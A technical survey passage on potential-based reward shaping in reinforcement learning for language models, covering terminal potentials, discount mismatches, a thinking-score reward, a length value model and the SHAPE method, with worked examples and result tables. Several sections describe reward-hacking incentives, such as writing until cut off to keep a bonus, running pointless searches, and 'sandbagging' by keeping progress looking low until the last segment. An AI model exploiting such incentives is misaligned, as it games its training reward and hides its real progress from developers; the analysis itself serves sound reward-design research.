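The algebra also shows why starting the potentials at zero cannot help in the long run. Once Φ has converged, −Φ(s, a) is the expected total of the expert's rewards from that point on. Adding it to the original action value gives the same result as adding the expert's reward directly, so by then using potentials does not protect the best policy from change. The successful grid experiment doesn't contradict this, because all potentials start at zero and the agent receives the advice only gradually.

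Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a two-by-two grid, with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. They then corrected it by adding Φ_t(s, a) back to each action value when the agent chooses an action. The corrected agent overcame the bad advice, but good advice made it slower than an agent with no advice. They explain that positive advice makes the potentials increasingly negative. The potential added back is then lower than the one used earlier to compute the reward, and this difference penalizes the recommended actions.

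Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, doesn't change the reward. The agent learns ordinary action values Q and, separately, the same Φ, and its greedy action is the one with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner, so the advice has influenced only which experiences it collected. This approach worked with both good and bad advice on the small grid, and it sped up learning with good advice on two larger tasks. On the small grid, however, they tuned the schedule to the quality of the advice, removing bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess the schedule.

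On the prefix tree, the running sum of step rewards turns any reward into a potential without a second learner, but it protects the best policy from change no better than the 2015 method does.

### When a language system leaves the tree

Some language systems don't keep the whole text as their state. An agent on a long task may replace its notes with a summary, or the software may cut off the oldest part of the context. A training program may also treat two differently worded steps as the same. Each of these can make different routes lead to the same state.

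Suppose an agent needs the date of a treaty and can query either a specialist database or a general search engine. Either way, the software replaces the agent's working with the same one-line summary, and the agent writes its answer from that. A grader gives 0.6 for the database, 0.2 for the search engine and 0.1 for writing the summary, so the rewards on the two routes to the summary total 0.7 and 0.3. If the summary is the state, its potential would have to be both 0.7 and 0.3 above that of the prompt, so the grader's reward is not potential-based. In the terms of Jenner and colleagues, the two routes form a diamond with a curl of 0.4.

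This difference can change the best choice. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the database charges a fee that the designer counts as −0.3. Without the grader, using the search engine earns 1 and using the database earns 0.7. The grader's bonuses raise these totals to 1.3 and 1.4, which makes the database the better choice.

To fix this, the designer can keep 0.6 and 0.2 as the potentials after the two queries and assign the summary a single potential, such as 0.5. Writing the summary then earns −0.1 after the database and 0.3 after the search engine. Both routes have a total of 0.5, and the search engine is again better by 0.3. Merging the routes at the summary forces the step rewards for reaching it to have the same total, but two answers written from it can still have different potentials. The totals for finished answers would have to match only if the answers led to the same end state.

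Whether a reward is potential-based also depends on which record defines the state. The training software may keep a complete log even though the model sees only the summary. If potentials are assigned to the log, each state again has only one route and the grader's original reward is potential-based, but the totals are still 0.7 and 0.3. Comparing totals gives the same answer whether the log or the summary defines the state. If the totals are equal, the step rewards leave the best policy unchanged, however little the model remembers.

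Cutting off old context can even bring back loops like the bicycle's. Suppose a model sees only the last 1,000 tokens and repeats a 50-token check until those tokens contain nothing else. One more repetition leaves the visible text unchanged. If the grader gives 0.1 for each check, the rewards around this loop have a positive sum, so no potential defined on the visible text can produce them. Adding the number of tokens written so far to the state would remove the loop, but two texts of the same length that differ only in the part cut off would still share a state.

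Different routes can sometimes be merged into one state without losing anything that matters for the task. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), an agent has to guess a hidden target using unreliable tools that cost money. The optimal policy depends only on the current probability of each possible target, the number of calls left and the remaining budget. The tools' results are independent of each other given the target, so two calls with the same results lead to the same state in either order.

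For example, suppose there are two equally likely targets. Tool A's result multiplies the odds of the true target by 1.5, and tool B's result multiplies them by 3. The probability of the true target rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to about 0.82 if A is called first, and from 0.5 to 0.75 to about 0.82 if B is called first. If the potential is the probability of the most likely target, the step rewards are about 0.10 and 0.22 with A first and 0.25 and 0.07 with B first, and both total about 0.32. A grader that gives an extra 0.2 for calling the cheaper tool first would make the totals differ.

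A grader can also merge histories that call for different actions. Wu and colleagues point out that a score based only on the latest tool result can overlook earlier evidence that changes which action is best. They prove that if two histories have no best action in common, but the cumulative step rewards give the actions the same values after both, a learner that follows these values must choose a suboptimal action after at least one of them.

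### Replies that the model does not choose

A search engine may return a useful page or a useless one, and a user may answer a question or change the subject. Wu and colleagues represent this with a history of the prompt, every action so far and every reply. The environment draws each reply at random, with probabilities that can depend on the whole history and the latest action. If the state is this full history, the states still form a tree, and every step reward is still a difference of potentials.

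The policy now controls only the probability of reaching each leaf, so safety depends on the expected bonus. In the undiscounted case, a step reward preserves the optimal policies for every outcome reward if and only if the expected summed bonus is the same under all policies. The proof for text without replies still works with expected bonuses in place of the bonuses.

This condition allows bonuses that depend on luck. Suppose a search returns a useful page with probability 0.25, and the grader gives 0.6 for a useful page and −0.2 for a useless one. The expected bonus of a search is 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0. An agent that searches and one that answers immediately therefore have the same expected bonus, although their actual totals may differ. The agent also can't raise its expected bonus by stopping after a lucky result, provided that each new search has an expected bonus of zero whatever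 happened before. If the grader gave 0 for useless pages, each search would have an expected bonus of 0.15. Ten pointless searches would then have an expected bonus of 1.5, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

Jenner and colleagues' converse result doesn't rule out such rewards, because its condition on actions fails here. An agent can choose a query but usually can't choose between the replies to it. However, a bonus that averages to zero is safe only if the designer knows the odds. If useful pages appear 30% of the time instead of 25%, the same grading adds an average of 0.04 per search. A well-written query may also have better odds than a careless one, which would let the agent raise its expected bonus.

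Any step reward that meets the condition is a potential difference plus a random term that averages zero for every action. The potential Φ(h) is minus the expected bonus still to come after history h. It is well defined because this expected bonus cannot depend on the policy. If it did for some reachable history, changing the policy only after that history would change the overall expectation. Φ is zero when the run ends, since no bonus is left. The designer can leave out the random term and use only the potential difference, which gives every complete history the same total whatever the odds.

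Wu and colleagues use potentials on histories in this way. They choose any bounded potential for the history before each decision, set it to zero at the end of the run, and add the discounted difference to the reward. With discount factor β and H decisions in all, the value of action a at decision t after history h becomes

β^(H−t) · Q_out(h, a) − Φ_t(h),

where Q_out is the best expected outcome reward after taking that action. The factor in front is positive and the same for all actions, as is the term subtracted, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The result holds for any reply probabilities, because the potentials cancel separately in each history.

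For other step rewards, Wu and colleagues give a condition weaker than policy invariance. After every history, each action that is best under the step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. The step rewards may break a tie between two equally good actions, but they must not make a worse action tie with the best. If every wrong action is worse than the best one by at least 0.2 in expected outcome reward, each action value under the step rewards can be off by any amount below 0.1 without making a wrong action look best. When Wu and colleagues trained models on this kind of task, outcome rewards and step rewards led to different decisions, and making the step rewards rank actions more as the outcome does shifted the models' choices accordingly.

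## Endings with different potentials: a two-goal example and a reward for good thinking

A potential-based reward can mislead an agent if two endings have different potentials, even in a task without loops or merging routes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with a single decision.

### Two goals and one decision

An agent in a state with potential 0 can move to goal g₁, which has an outcome reward of 0, or to goal g₂, which has an outcome reward of 100. Either move ends the task. The designer has badly misjudged the goals and given g₁ a potential of 1,000 and g₂ a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for the two moves are

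g₁: 0 + 1000γ

g₂: 100 + 10γ.

The agent prefers the worse goal when 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, or γ > 10/99 ≈ 0.1, which is far below the discount factors in common use. Without discounting, the totals are 1,000 for the worse goal and 110 for the better one. Lowering γ doesn't prevent this in general, because for any fixed γ above zero, a large enough gap between the potentials makes the agent choose the worse goal.

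The example doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, which for γ below 1 is about tasks that never end. If the agent stayed at g₁ forever, with no further outcome reward but with continued shaping, each later round would add γ · 1000 − 1000. With γ = 0.9, the agent would gain 900 on arrival and lose 100 in every later round, and the discounted losses would add up to exactly 900. The shaping rewards would also cancel at g₂, on a smaller scale, leaving the correct totals of 0 and 100. But training programs normally stop a run when the agent reaches a goal, so the agent keeps the 900.

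Different terminal potentials can also change how several agents play. Grześ uses a game in which one agent's first move leads either to a safe ending worth 9 or to a second round. In the second round, the agents get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. If the mismatched ending has potential M and all other states have potential 0, a mismatch is worth M − 10 without discounting. Once M exceeds 20, mismatching becomes a Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which neither agent gains by changing only its own), which it was not in the original game.

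### A repair that fails one step earlier

In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed omitting the shaping reward on the transition into a goal. This solves the two-goal example because only the outcome rewards of 0 and 100 remain. But he later pointed out that the states just before the goals can have the same mismatch in potentials.

For example, suppose a corridor leads to each goal and has the same potential as that goal, 1,000 for g₁ and 10 for g₂. With γ = 1, the agent gains 1,000 by entering the corridor to g₁ and nothing by moving from there to g₁. On the other route, it gains 10 by entering the corridor and 100 by moving from there to g₂. The totals are again 1,000 and 110.

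The rule that works sets the potential of every goal to zero. The last step out of the first corridor then has a shaping reward of 0 − 1000 = −1000, which cancels the gain from entering it. In his conference talk, Grześ compared this rule with the one from his thesis and with the requirement in the 1999 paper. All three are applied to the corridors in the following totals.

| Rule | What has to be zero | Total for g₁ | Total for g₂ |
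|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 paper | Shaping reward for leaving a goal | 1,000 | 110 |
| 2010 thesis | Shaping reward for entering a goal | 1,000 | 110 |
| 2017 paper | Potential of the goal | 0 | 100 |

The 1999 requirement has no effect here because the agent never acts after reaching a goal. The goal's potential affects the reward for the step into the goal. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the undiscounted version of the original theorem assumes a single end state, which rules out two separate goals.

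Grześ confirms the rule with a second argument, which treats the agent's movements as a flow through the states. Under any policy, the agent leaves each intermediate state as often as it enters it, so the potentials of these states cancel. This leaves a constant for the starting state and the average potential of the goals, weighted by the probability of ending at each. The average is the same for every policy only if all goals have the same potential.

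### The last step pays everything back

As with the openings A and B, the last step before an ending with zero potential cancels whatever potential the agent has gained or lost. Suppose a grader assigns potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to a proof as it grows, and the model then finishes it. With γ = 1, the step rewards are +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 and −0.9. If the potential had instead fallen from 0 to −0.2 and then to −0.5, the step rewards would have been −0.2, −0.3 and +0.5. The step rewards sum to zero in both cases. At the last step of the first proof, the total reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for a correct ending and −0.9 for a wrong one, so the difference is still 1.

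The rule also applies to runs that stop because time is up. Grześ notes that with a fixed number of steps, any state in which a run stops is a terminal state. An answer cut off at the length limit therefore needs a potential of zero, just like one that the model finished. If a programmer set the potential to zero only after the end-of-sequence token, a model that had reached a potential of 0.9 would lose it by finishing but could keep it by writing until the software cut it off. A wrong finished answer would then have a total reward of 0, and an unfinished one 0.9.

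The same state can be an ending in one run and an intermediate state in another. Its potential has to be zero only in the runs that end there, so the potential becomes time-dependent, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes it. Text with a fixed length limit doesn't need this refinement, because a given prefix either always ends the run or never does. But if a developer raises the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens during training, an unfinished text of 8,000 tokens is no longer an ending and can have a nonzero potential.

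### Good and bad endings share a potential

Requiring every ending to have zero potential also prevents a designer from marking some endings as bad. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, encountered this problem when they generated potentials automatically. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages, and the agent moves between stages as events happen. In one of their tasks, an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. Delivering the coffee earns 1 and breaking a decoration earns 0, and either event ends the run.

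Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the diagram as a simple decision problem, solve it, and use the negative of each stage's value as the potential. With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at both endings. An agent that breaks a decoration before fetching the coffee therefore receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9. If it breaks one after fetching the coffee, it receives 1.0, the same shaping reward as for delivering the coffee. They regret that they can't give the bad ending a lower potential, because the theorem requires the same value for all endings.

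Even so, the best policy doesn't change. An agent that wanders around forever without fetching coffee receives 0.09 per step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is also 0.9. Every run, including the successful ones, gains the same 0.9, so breaking a decoration has no advantage over doing nothing. But the agent receives its 0.9 all at once for breaking a decoration and only gradually for wandering, which is awkward for a learner that hasn't yet discovered delivery. In the grid-world experiments, the shaping still helped two of the three learning methods tested, but it didn't help in the continuous environments.

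*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) raises another objection to setting terminal potentials to zero. If a task gives a reward only at the goal, all failed runs again have the same return, so the agent has no lasting reason to explore near the goal. The paper's method keeps the terminal potentials nonzero, but this loses the general guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

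### A reward for good thinking

Someone training a language model may want to distinguish between endings that receive the same outcome reward. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Haoran Zhang and colleagues do this with a Thinking Reward Model, a network that scores the quality of a reasoning trace, the text a model writes to work through a problem before responding. They consider a trace good if it avoids needless branches and repeated checks, stays on the problem, and uses concise, valid steps.

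The network was trained only on traces that led to correct answers, collected from several open models. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared pairs of traces for the same problem, and the network learned from 103,000 of these comparisons to give a higher score to the trace judged better. It agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 88.6% of the pairs set aside for testing. Because all the training traces reached correct answers, the score is meant to measure how well a model reasons, while a separate verifier checks whether its answer is correct.

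The two signals are combined in the formula

r = r_v · (1 − α + α · σ(r_t)).

Here r_v is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, r_t is the thinking score, α is a weight set to 0.2, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore between 0.8 and 1 for a correct answer, depending on its thinking score, and 0 for any wrong answer. Haoran Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as r_v alone.

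### What the proof leaves out

To support this claim, they present the thinking score as a potential. For a partial text, Φ is the thinking score if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The step rewards are the usual potential differences. Summed over a correct answer of T tokens, they leave

γ^T · (score of the finished answer) − (score of the prompt).

Haoran Zhang and colleagues assume that the prompt's score is zero. The total for a correct answer is then γ^T times the score of the finished answer, and the total for a wrong answer is zero. They note the practical benefit that the network never has to score an unfinished text. They then replace the score with its sigmoid, which bounds the bonus. The result is their training reward, though the match is exact only if γ = 1.

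They make no assumption about the potential of finished answers. The term that remains in the sum is the terminal potential, which Grześ showed can change the best policy. One of the three works they cite for potential-based shaping, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives zero terminal potentials as a condition for invariance.

The formal proof repeats the calculation from 1999, with the thinking score as the potential. Its conclusion is that the optimal action values of the shaped task equal the original ones minus α times the score of the current state. This can hold at a finished answer only if the potential there is zero, as in the undiscounted version of the 1999 theorem. If it were zero, the theorem would be true, but the total bonus would vanish and the reward for a whole answer would be only (1 − α) · r_v, which does not depend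 on the thinking score.

The proof also omits the condition that the answer is correct, which is part of the potential's definition. Correctness depends on how the text ends, so the potential as defined has no single value for an opening that can lead to both right and wrong answers.

### Which answers change rank

We can settle the claim with the equal-bonus condition, without using potentials. Relative to r_v, a correct answer gets a bonus of −α(1 − σ(r_t)), between −0.2 and 0, and a wrong answer gets 0. Correct answers with different thinking scores get different bonuses, so the set of optimal policies changes.

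For example, suppose two correct answers have thinking scores of 0.9 and 0.4 after the sigmoid. Their rewards are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. A policy that writes each of them half the time is optimal for correctness, but it averages 0.93 under the combined reward and is no longer optimal. Only the order among correct answers can change, because wrong answers stay tied at 0 and every correct answer stays above every wrong one.

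Half of the theorem therefore holds. If a correct answer is reachable, every policy that is optimal under the combined reward writes only correct answers and so is optimal for correctness. This follows from multiplying by r_v. The converse fails because a policy can be optimal for correctness and still write answers with mediocre reasoning. Excluding such policies is the purpose of the design for a developer who prefers tidy reasoning, but it also excludes correct solutions that score below the highest, which is a loss for a developer who wants variety.

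The guarantee is weaker for policies that are not optimal, which includes nearly all trained models. Suppose a model can adopt a brisk style that is right 85% of the time with an average thinking score of 0.9, or a laborious style that is right 92% of the time with an average score of 0.4. The expected rewards are 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.833 and 0.92 × 0.88 = 0.810, so training favours the less accurate style. An equal bonus for every answer couldn't cause this. The possible loss of accuracy is limited, though, because a correct answer always earns more than 0.8, so a less accurate policy can earn a higher expected reward only if it has more than 80% of the other's accuracy.

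### What the thinking score adds in training

Haoran Zhang and colleagues trained three models on a set of science and mathematics problems with checkable answers. They compared their reward with a reward for correctness alone and with a version of their formula that replaces their own network with ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model. The table gives average percentage scores on five general reasoning and science benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

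| Model | Benchmarks | Before training | Correctness alone | With ReasonFlux | With thinking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 10.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 14.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science | 20.3 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Science | 22.2 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
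| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 16.3 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

Compared with correctness alone, the thinking score added 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points, with the largest gain for the Llama model on the science benchmarks. Results were higher in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the gain doesn't depend on this particular network, since ReasonFlux also beat correctness alone in all six averages. With the thinking score, training the 7B model on four graphics processors took 49 hours instead of 44.

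These gains are in accuracy, so the preference for tidy reasoning did not make answers less accurate in these experiments. One likely reason is that good reasoning and correct answers tend to occur together. When Qwen3-8B wrote 16 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition and the network selected the one with the best reasoning, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 44.7% for a single attempt. The network's training data contained no incorrect traces.

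The training method suggests another reason. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, a reward for correctness alone is the same for each, and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding the thinking score makes the rewards differ again. Haoran Zhang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the improvement from each update, which grows with the spread of the thinking scores. The bound can't in general apply to correctness when all the answers in a group are correct, because a model that already answers the problem correctly every time has no room to improve.

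Because of the division by the standard deviation, a small weight α keeps the adjusted rewards of correct answers close together only when the group also contains a wrong answer. In a group of two correct answers with rewards of 0.98 and 0.88, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1, the same as for a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0. Any positive α would give the same result, so in an all-correct group the preference for better reasoning is as strong as the preference for correctness would be in a mixed one. If the group also contains a wrong answer, the three adjusted rewards are about 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, compared with 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for correctness alone.

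## Discounting and the length of the answer

In the potential-based version of the thinking reward, the bonus for a correct answer of T tokens was γ^T times its score. With γ = 0.99, a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the return after 10 tokens and 0.33 after 100, so equally good reasoning earns less in a longer answer. Most of the results for γ = 1 carry over to discounted returns, but nearly all of them then depend on the length of the answer.

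### A potential that grows with every token

The running-sum construction needs one change. Let D(s_t) be the discounted sum of the step rewards on the path from the prompt to the prefix s_t, with weight 1 for the first step, γ for the second and so on. Define

Φ(s_t) = γ^(−t) · D(s_t).

The next step reward F enters D with weight γ^t, so

γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) = γ^(−t) · [D(s_{t+1}) − D(s_t)] = γ^(−t) · γ^t · F = F.

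Each prefix has a fixed token count t, so Φ has a single value for each prefix. Every step reward on the tree is therefore potential-based for any γ above 0.

This potential can become very large. Suppose a grader gives 1 for the first token and nothing after that. D stays at 1, and with γ = 0.99 the potential is about 2.7 after 100 tokens and 23,000 after 1,000. It has to grow because the reward for a later step is 0 only if γΦ(next state) equals Φ(current state). At the end of a 1,000-token answer, the final term γ^T Φ(s_T) is 0.99^1000 × 23,000, which is 1, the reward for the first token.

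Jenner and colleagues use the argument that the final term vanishes in long episodes. That argument requires a bounded potential, so it fails here. Many hand-chosen potentials are bounded, such as an estimated chance of success, which lies between 0 and 1. After 1,000 tokens, such a potential contributes at most 0.00004 to the return.

But the outcome reward shrinks as well. It comes with the last token and has weight γ^(T−1), so the shaped return of an answer is

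γ^(T−1) · [R(y) + γΦ(y)] − Φ(prompt).

Two answers of the same length therefore rank by R(y) + γΦ(y), whatever that length is. If both goals in the two-goal example were a thousand steps away, both totals would shrink by the same factor and the agent would still choose the worse goal. Grześ mentions a theorem by Eck and colleagues in which policy invariance returns as the horizon approaches infinity. That limit is of little use for a task with a single reward at the end, because the outcome reward approaches zero along with the error.

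### Why equal endings are no longer enough

With discounting, a step reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every outcome reward if and only if the discounted bonus, γ^T Φ(y) − Φ(prompt), is the same for all finished answers. The earlier proof still works if we scale up the opposing outcome reward to offset its discount.

At γ = 1, a potential c shared by all endings adds c to the return of every answer, so the best policy stays the same. When γ is below 1, it adds γ^T c to the return of an answer of T tokens. For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.904 for an answer of 10 tokens and 0.366 for one of 100. A positive c therefore favours short answers, and a negative c favours long ones. When answers differ in length, only c = 0 is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

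This effect can outweigh the reward for correctness. Suppose the model can write a wrong answer of 10 tokens or a correct one of 100. With zero terminal potentials, the wrong answer earns 0 and the correct one earns 0.99^99, or 0.370. With terminal potentials of 1, the wrong answer earns 0.904 and the correct one earns 0.370 + 0.366 = 0.736, so the best policy writes the wrong answer.

The pressure to stop is present throughout the answer. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* gives the shaped return from an arbitrary step t, and the final term is γ^(N−t) Φ_N, where N is the last step. The discount on Φ_N depends only on how many tokens are left to write. With γ = 0.99 and a terminal potential of 1, a model gains 0.99 if it finishes with its next token and 0.366 if it writes another 100.

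Constant potentials are closely related to length penalties. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding a constant k to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential k/(γ − 1). If γ = 0.99 and each token is penalized by 0.01, the potential is −0.01/−0.01 = 1 everywhere, including at the endings. In a task that never ends, every path would then have the same total discounted penalty of 1. A text that ends after T tokens has a total discounted penalty of 1 − γ^T, which is 0.096 for 10 tokens and 0.634 for 100. The paper adds that earlier work on constant reward shifts missed this, and that such a shift can change the optimal policy when episodes end.

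Setting γ = 1 removes these complications. The running-sum potential then grows only if the step rewards accumulate, and the outcome reward is the same at every length. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward for a correct answer is 0.914 after 10 tokens and 0.370 after 100. Policy invariance wouldn't remove this preference for shorter answers, because the preference is part of the discounted task.

### When shaping and returns use different discounts

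A programmer may copy the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99 from a textbook into a program that adds up rewards without discounting. Call the discount in the shaping formula g and the one in the return γ. On the way to an ending with zero potential, each intermediate potential Φ(s_k) enters the return twice, with weight γ^(k−1)g when the model reaches s_k and weight −γ^k when it leaves. The sum of the step rewards is

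−Φ(prompt) + (g − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2)Φ(s_{T−1})].

The bracket disappears only if g = γ or the potentials cancel. With g = 0.99 and γ = 1, the answer's total reward falls by 0.01 times the sum of its intermediate potentials. If these are all 0.5, the reduction is 0.045 for a 10-token answer and about 5 for a 1,000-token answer, which is five times the reward for being correct. Each extra token lowers the total by 0.005, so a wrong answer gets a higher total reward than a correct one that is more than 200 tokens longer.

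The penalty per token depends on the potential, so it isn't quite a penalty for length. A 1,000-token answer loses about 9 in reward if its prefixes look promising throughout, with a potential of 0.9, and about 1 if their potential is 0.1. The learner therefore gains by making its work look hopeless until the last step. If the potentials are negative, every extra token adds reward instead.

In the reverse case, the return is discounted at γ = 0.99 but the shaping formula has no discount. The intermediate potentials then add to the return. If they are constant at 0.5, they add 0.5 · (1 − γ^(T−1)), which is 0.043 over 10 tokens and almost 0.5 over 1,000. As the answer gets longer, this bonus levels off but the outcome reward keeps shrinking. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with potentials of 0.9 therefore totals 0.90, more than the 0.685 for a correct answer of 100 tokens with potentials of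 0.5, before adding the −Φ(prompt) that both share.

The equivalence between shaping and starting values also requires the shaping term and the learner to use the same discount. In the proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* (Wiewiora, 2003), one learner receives γΦ(s′) as part of its shaped reward. The other has Φ(s′) in its starting values and multiplies it by γ when it looks one step ahead. Their updates match only if the two discounts are equal.

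A mismatched reward is still potential-based, like every step reward on the tree, but its potential is the running sum of the reward, not the Φ that the programmer wrote down. Setting Φ to zero at the endings does not make the running sum the same at every ending.

### A potential that measures what is left to write

Length can also be the thing that the potential measures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a network to predict how much text a model has yet to write. They charge each token 1 − γ, with nothing for the end-of-sequence step. If the answer has L tokens, the discounted return from position t is

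−(1 − γ^(L−t)).

This value is close to −1 when many tokens remain and reaches 0 at the end. Any finished text supplies the targets, so nobody has to label data. Zhen Zhang and colleagues choose γ so that the value starts at −0.99 for an answer at the 99th percentile of length. If that length were 10,000 tokens, γ would be about 0.9995.

The network was tested mainly as a way to steer a finished model towards shorter text. On a set of school-level arithmetic problems, steering kept accuracy at about 63% with answers averaging roughly 200 tokens, while cutting answers off at a fixed budget gave about 6% accuracy at the same average length. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, predicted the length of answers to mathematics prompts before the first token was generated, with a mean relative error of 9.8%.

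In an appendix they describe two ways to use the network in reinforcement learning, though they did not train a model with either. The first adds the per-token penalty to the objective, which they acknowledge makes the model prefer shorter answers. The second uses the network's prediction as a potential, to leave the objective unchanged. A word such as "wait" tends to increase the expected length of the rest of the answer, and "therefore" tends to reduce it, so the step reward would tend to be lower for "wait". The sum of the step rewards over the whole answer would still not depend on the answer's length.

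That sum requires the potential to end at zero, but the network's output lies strictly between −1 and 0, so Zhen Zhang and colleagues set the potential to zero by hand at the end-of-sequence token. An answer cut off by the length limit also needs its final potential set to zero. Otherwise it keeps its negative potential and, without discounting, loses up to 1 compared with a finished answer.

The paper's result also requires that the task be a discounted decision process, that the return and the shaping term share one discount factor, and that the potential stay fixed while the policy trains. The last condition is awkward because the network that computes the potential learned from a particular policy's behavior, which changes during training. The paper recommends freezing the network anyway. Its predictions may become inaccurate, but the best policy stays the same whether or not they are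 accurate.

The condition on discounts is easy to violate, since training for language models usually has γ = 1 while the network's γ is always below 1. If the shaping formula uses the network's γ but the rewards are summed without discounting, longer answers gain more reward, because the potentials are negative. If the network predicts the remaining length exactly from the first token on, an answer at the 99th percentile of length gains about 3.6, and one half as long gains about 1.4. A wrong answer of the full length then gets a total of about 3.6, while a correct one of half the length gets about 2.4. The shaping therefore favours length when it should reward progress towards the end.

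The fix is to use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with undiscounted returns. The γ in the network's targets only sets the scale on which the network's output represents length, and a potential can have any scale.

### A deliberate tax on long segments

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, want shorter answers and choose the discount in their shaping term to get them. They cut each answer into segments, eight for their smaller models, at tokens where the model was especially uncertain. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately, in at most 16 tokens, and repeat this several times. The potential is the share of these forced answers that are correct. A segment that starts at s_k and ends at s_{k+1} then gets the credit

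A_k = R + α · [γ_k Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)],

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3. The discount γ_k falls in a straight line as the segment gets longer, from 1 down to 0.9 at a reference length, and stays at 0.9 beyond it.

If a segment raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75, the term in brackets is close to 0.25 for a very short segment and 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175 for one at the reference length. In general, the term equals the gain in potential minus (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_{k+1}). Ai and colleagues approximate this deduction by (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_k), which uses the potential at the start of the segment, and call it a "reasoning tax". If two segments have the same starting potential and the same gain, the longer one earns less, so the tax separates progress from verbosity. The same gain also earns more when the problem still looks difficult. At γ_k = 0.9, going from 0 to 0.3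 earns 0.27, while going from 0.6 to 0.9 earns 0.21.

Ai and colleagues intend the length pressure. They argue that strictly preserving the original policy is "suboptimal" because the original objective ignores how much the model writes. They give up policy invariance and prove the weaker result that every correct answer has a higher total reward than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. This follows because, in their accounting, a wrong answer totals at most α and a correct one at least 1 − α.

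Their total counts the outcome reward once per segment, but the conclusion also holds for eight segments if we count it once. Discounting the seven intermediate potentials can then take at most 0.3 × 7 × 0.1 = 0.21 from a correct answer, and the potential of the finished text, which they do not set to zero, can add at most 0.3 to a wrong one. Leaving out the prompt's potential, which all answers share, a correct answer gets at least 0.79 and a wrong one at most 0.30. As with the thinking score, the best policies write only correct answers, but some correct answers are no longer among the best. The length penalty stays below the reward for correctness because the discount applies to eight segments instead of thousands of tokens.

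However, the tax depends on the potential as well as on length. For a correct answer with eight segments at the reference length, the tax is 0.189 if the intermediate potentials are 0.9 and 0.021 if they are 0.1. A model therefore gets a higher total if it keeps the problem looking unsolved until the last segment. Ai and colleagues call this sandbagging and raise it as an objection to an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), whose credit is R + α · [R − Φ(s_k)]. (No term adds the intermediate potentials back, so they do not cancel when this credit is summed, although Ai and colleagues write that they do.) SHAPE has a weaker form of the same incentive, because its sum subtracts at most a tenth of each intermediate potential. In training, the share of segments that lowered the potential declined steadily under SHAPE and had late spikes under MRT, so there is no sign that the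 model exploited the remaining incentive in SHAPE.

Ai and colleagues compared both methods with a reward for correctness alone. The table gives average accuracy and answer length on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Correctness alone | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
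| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

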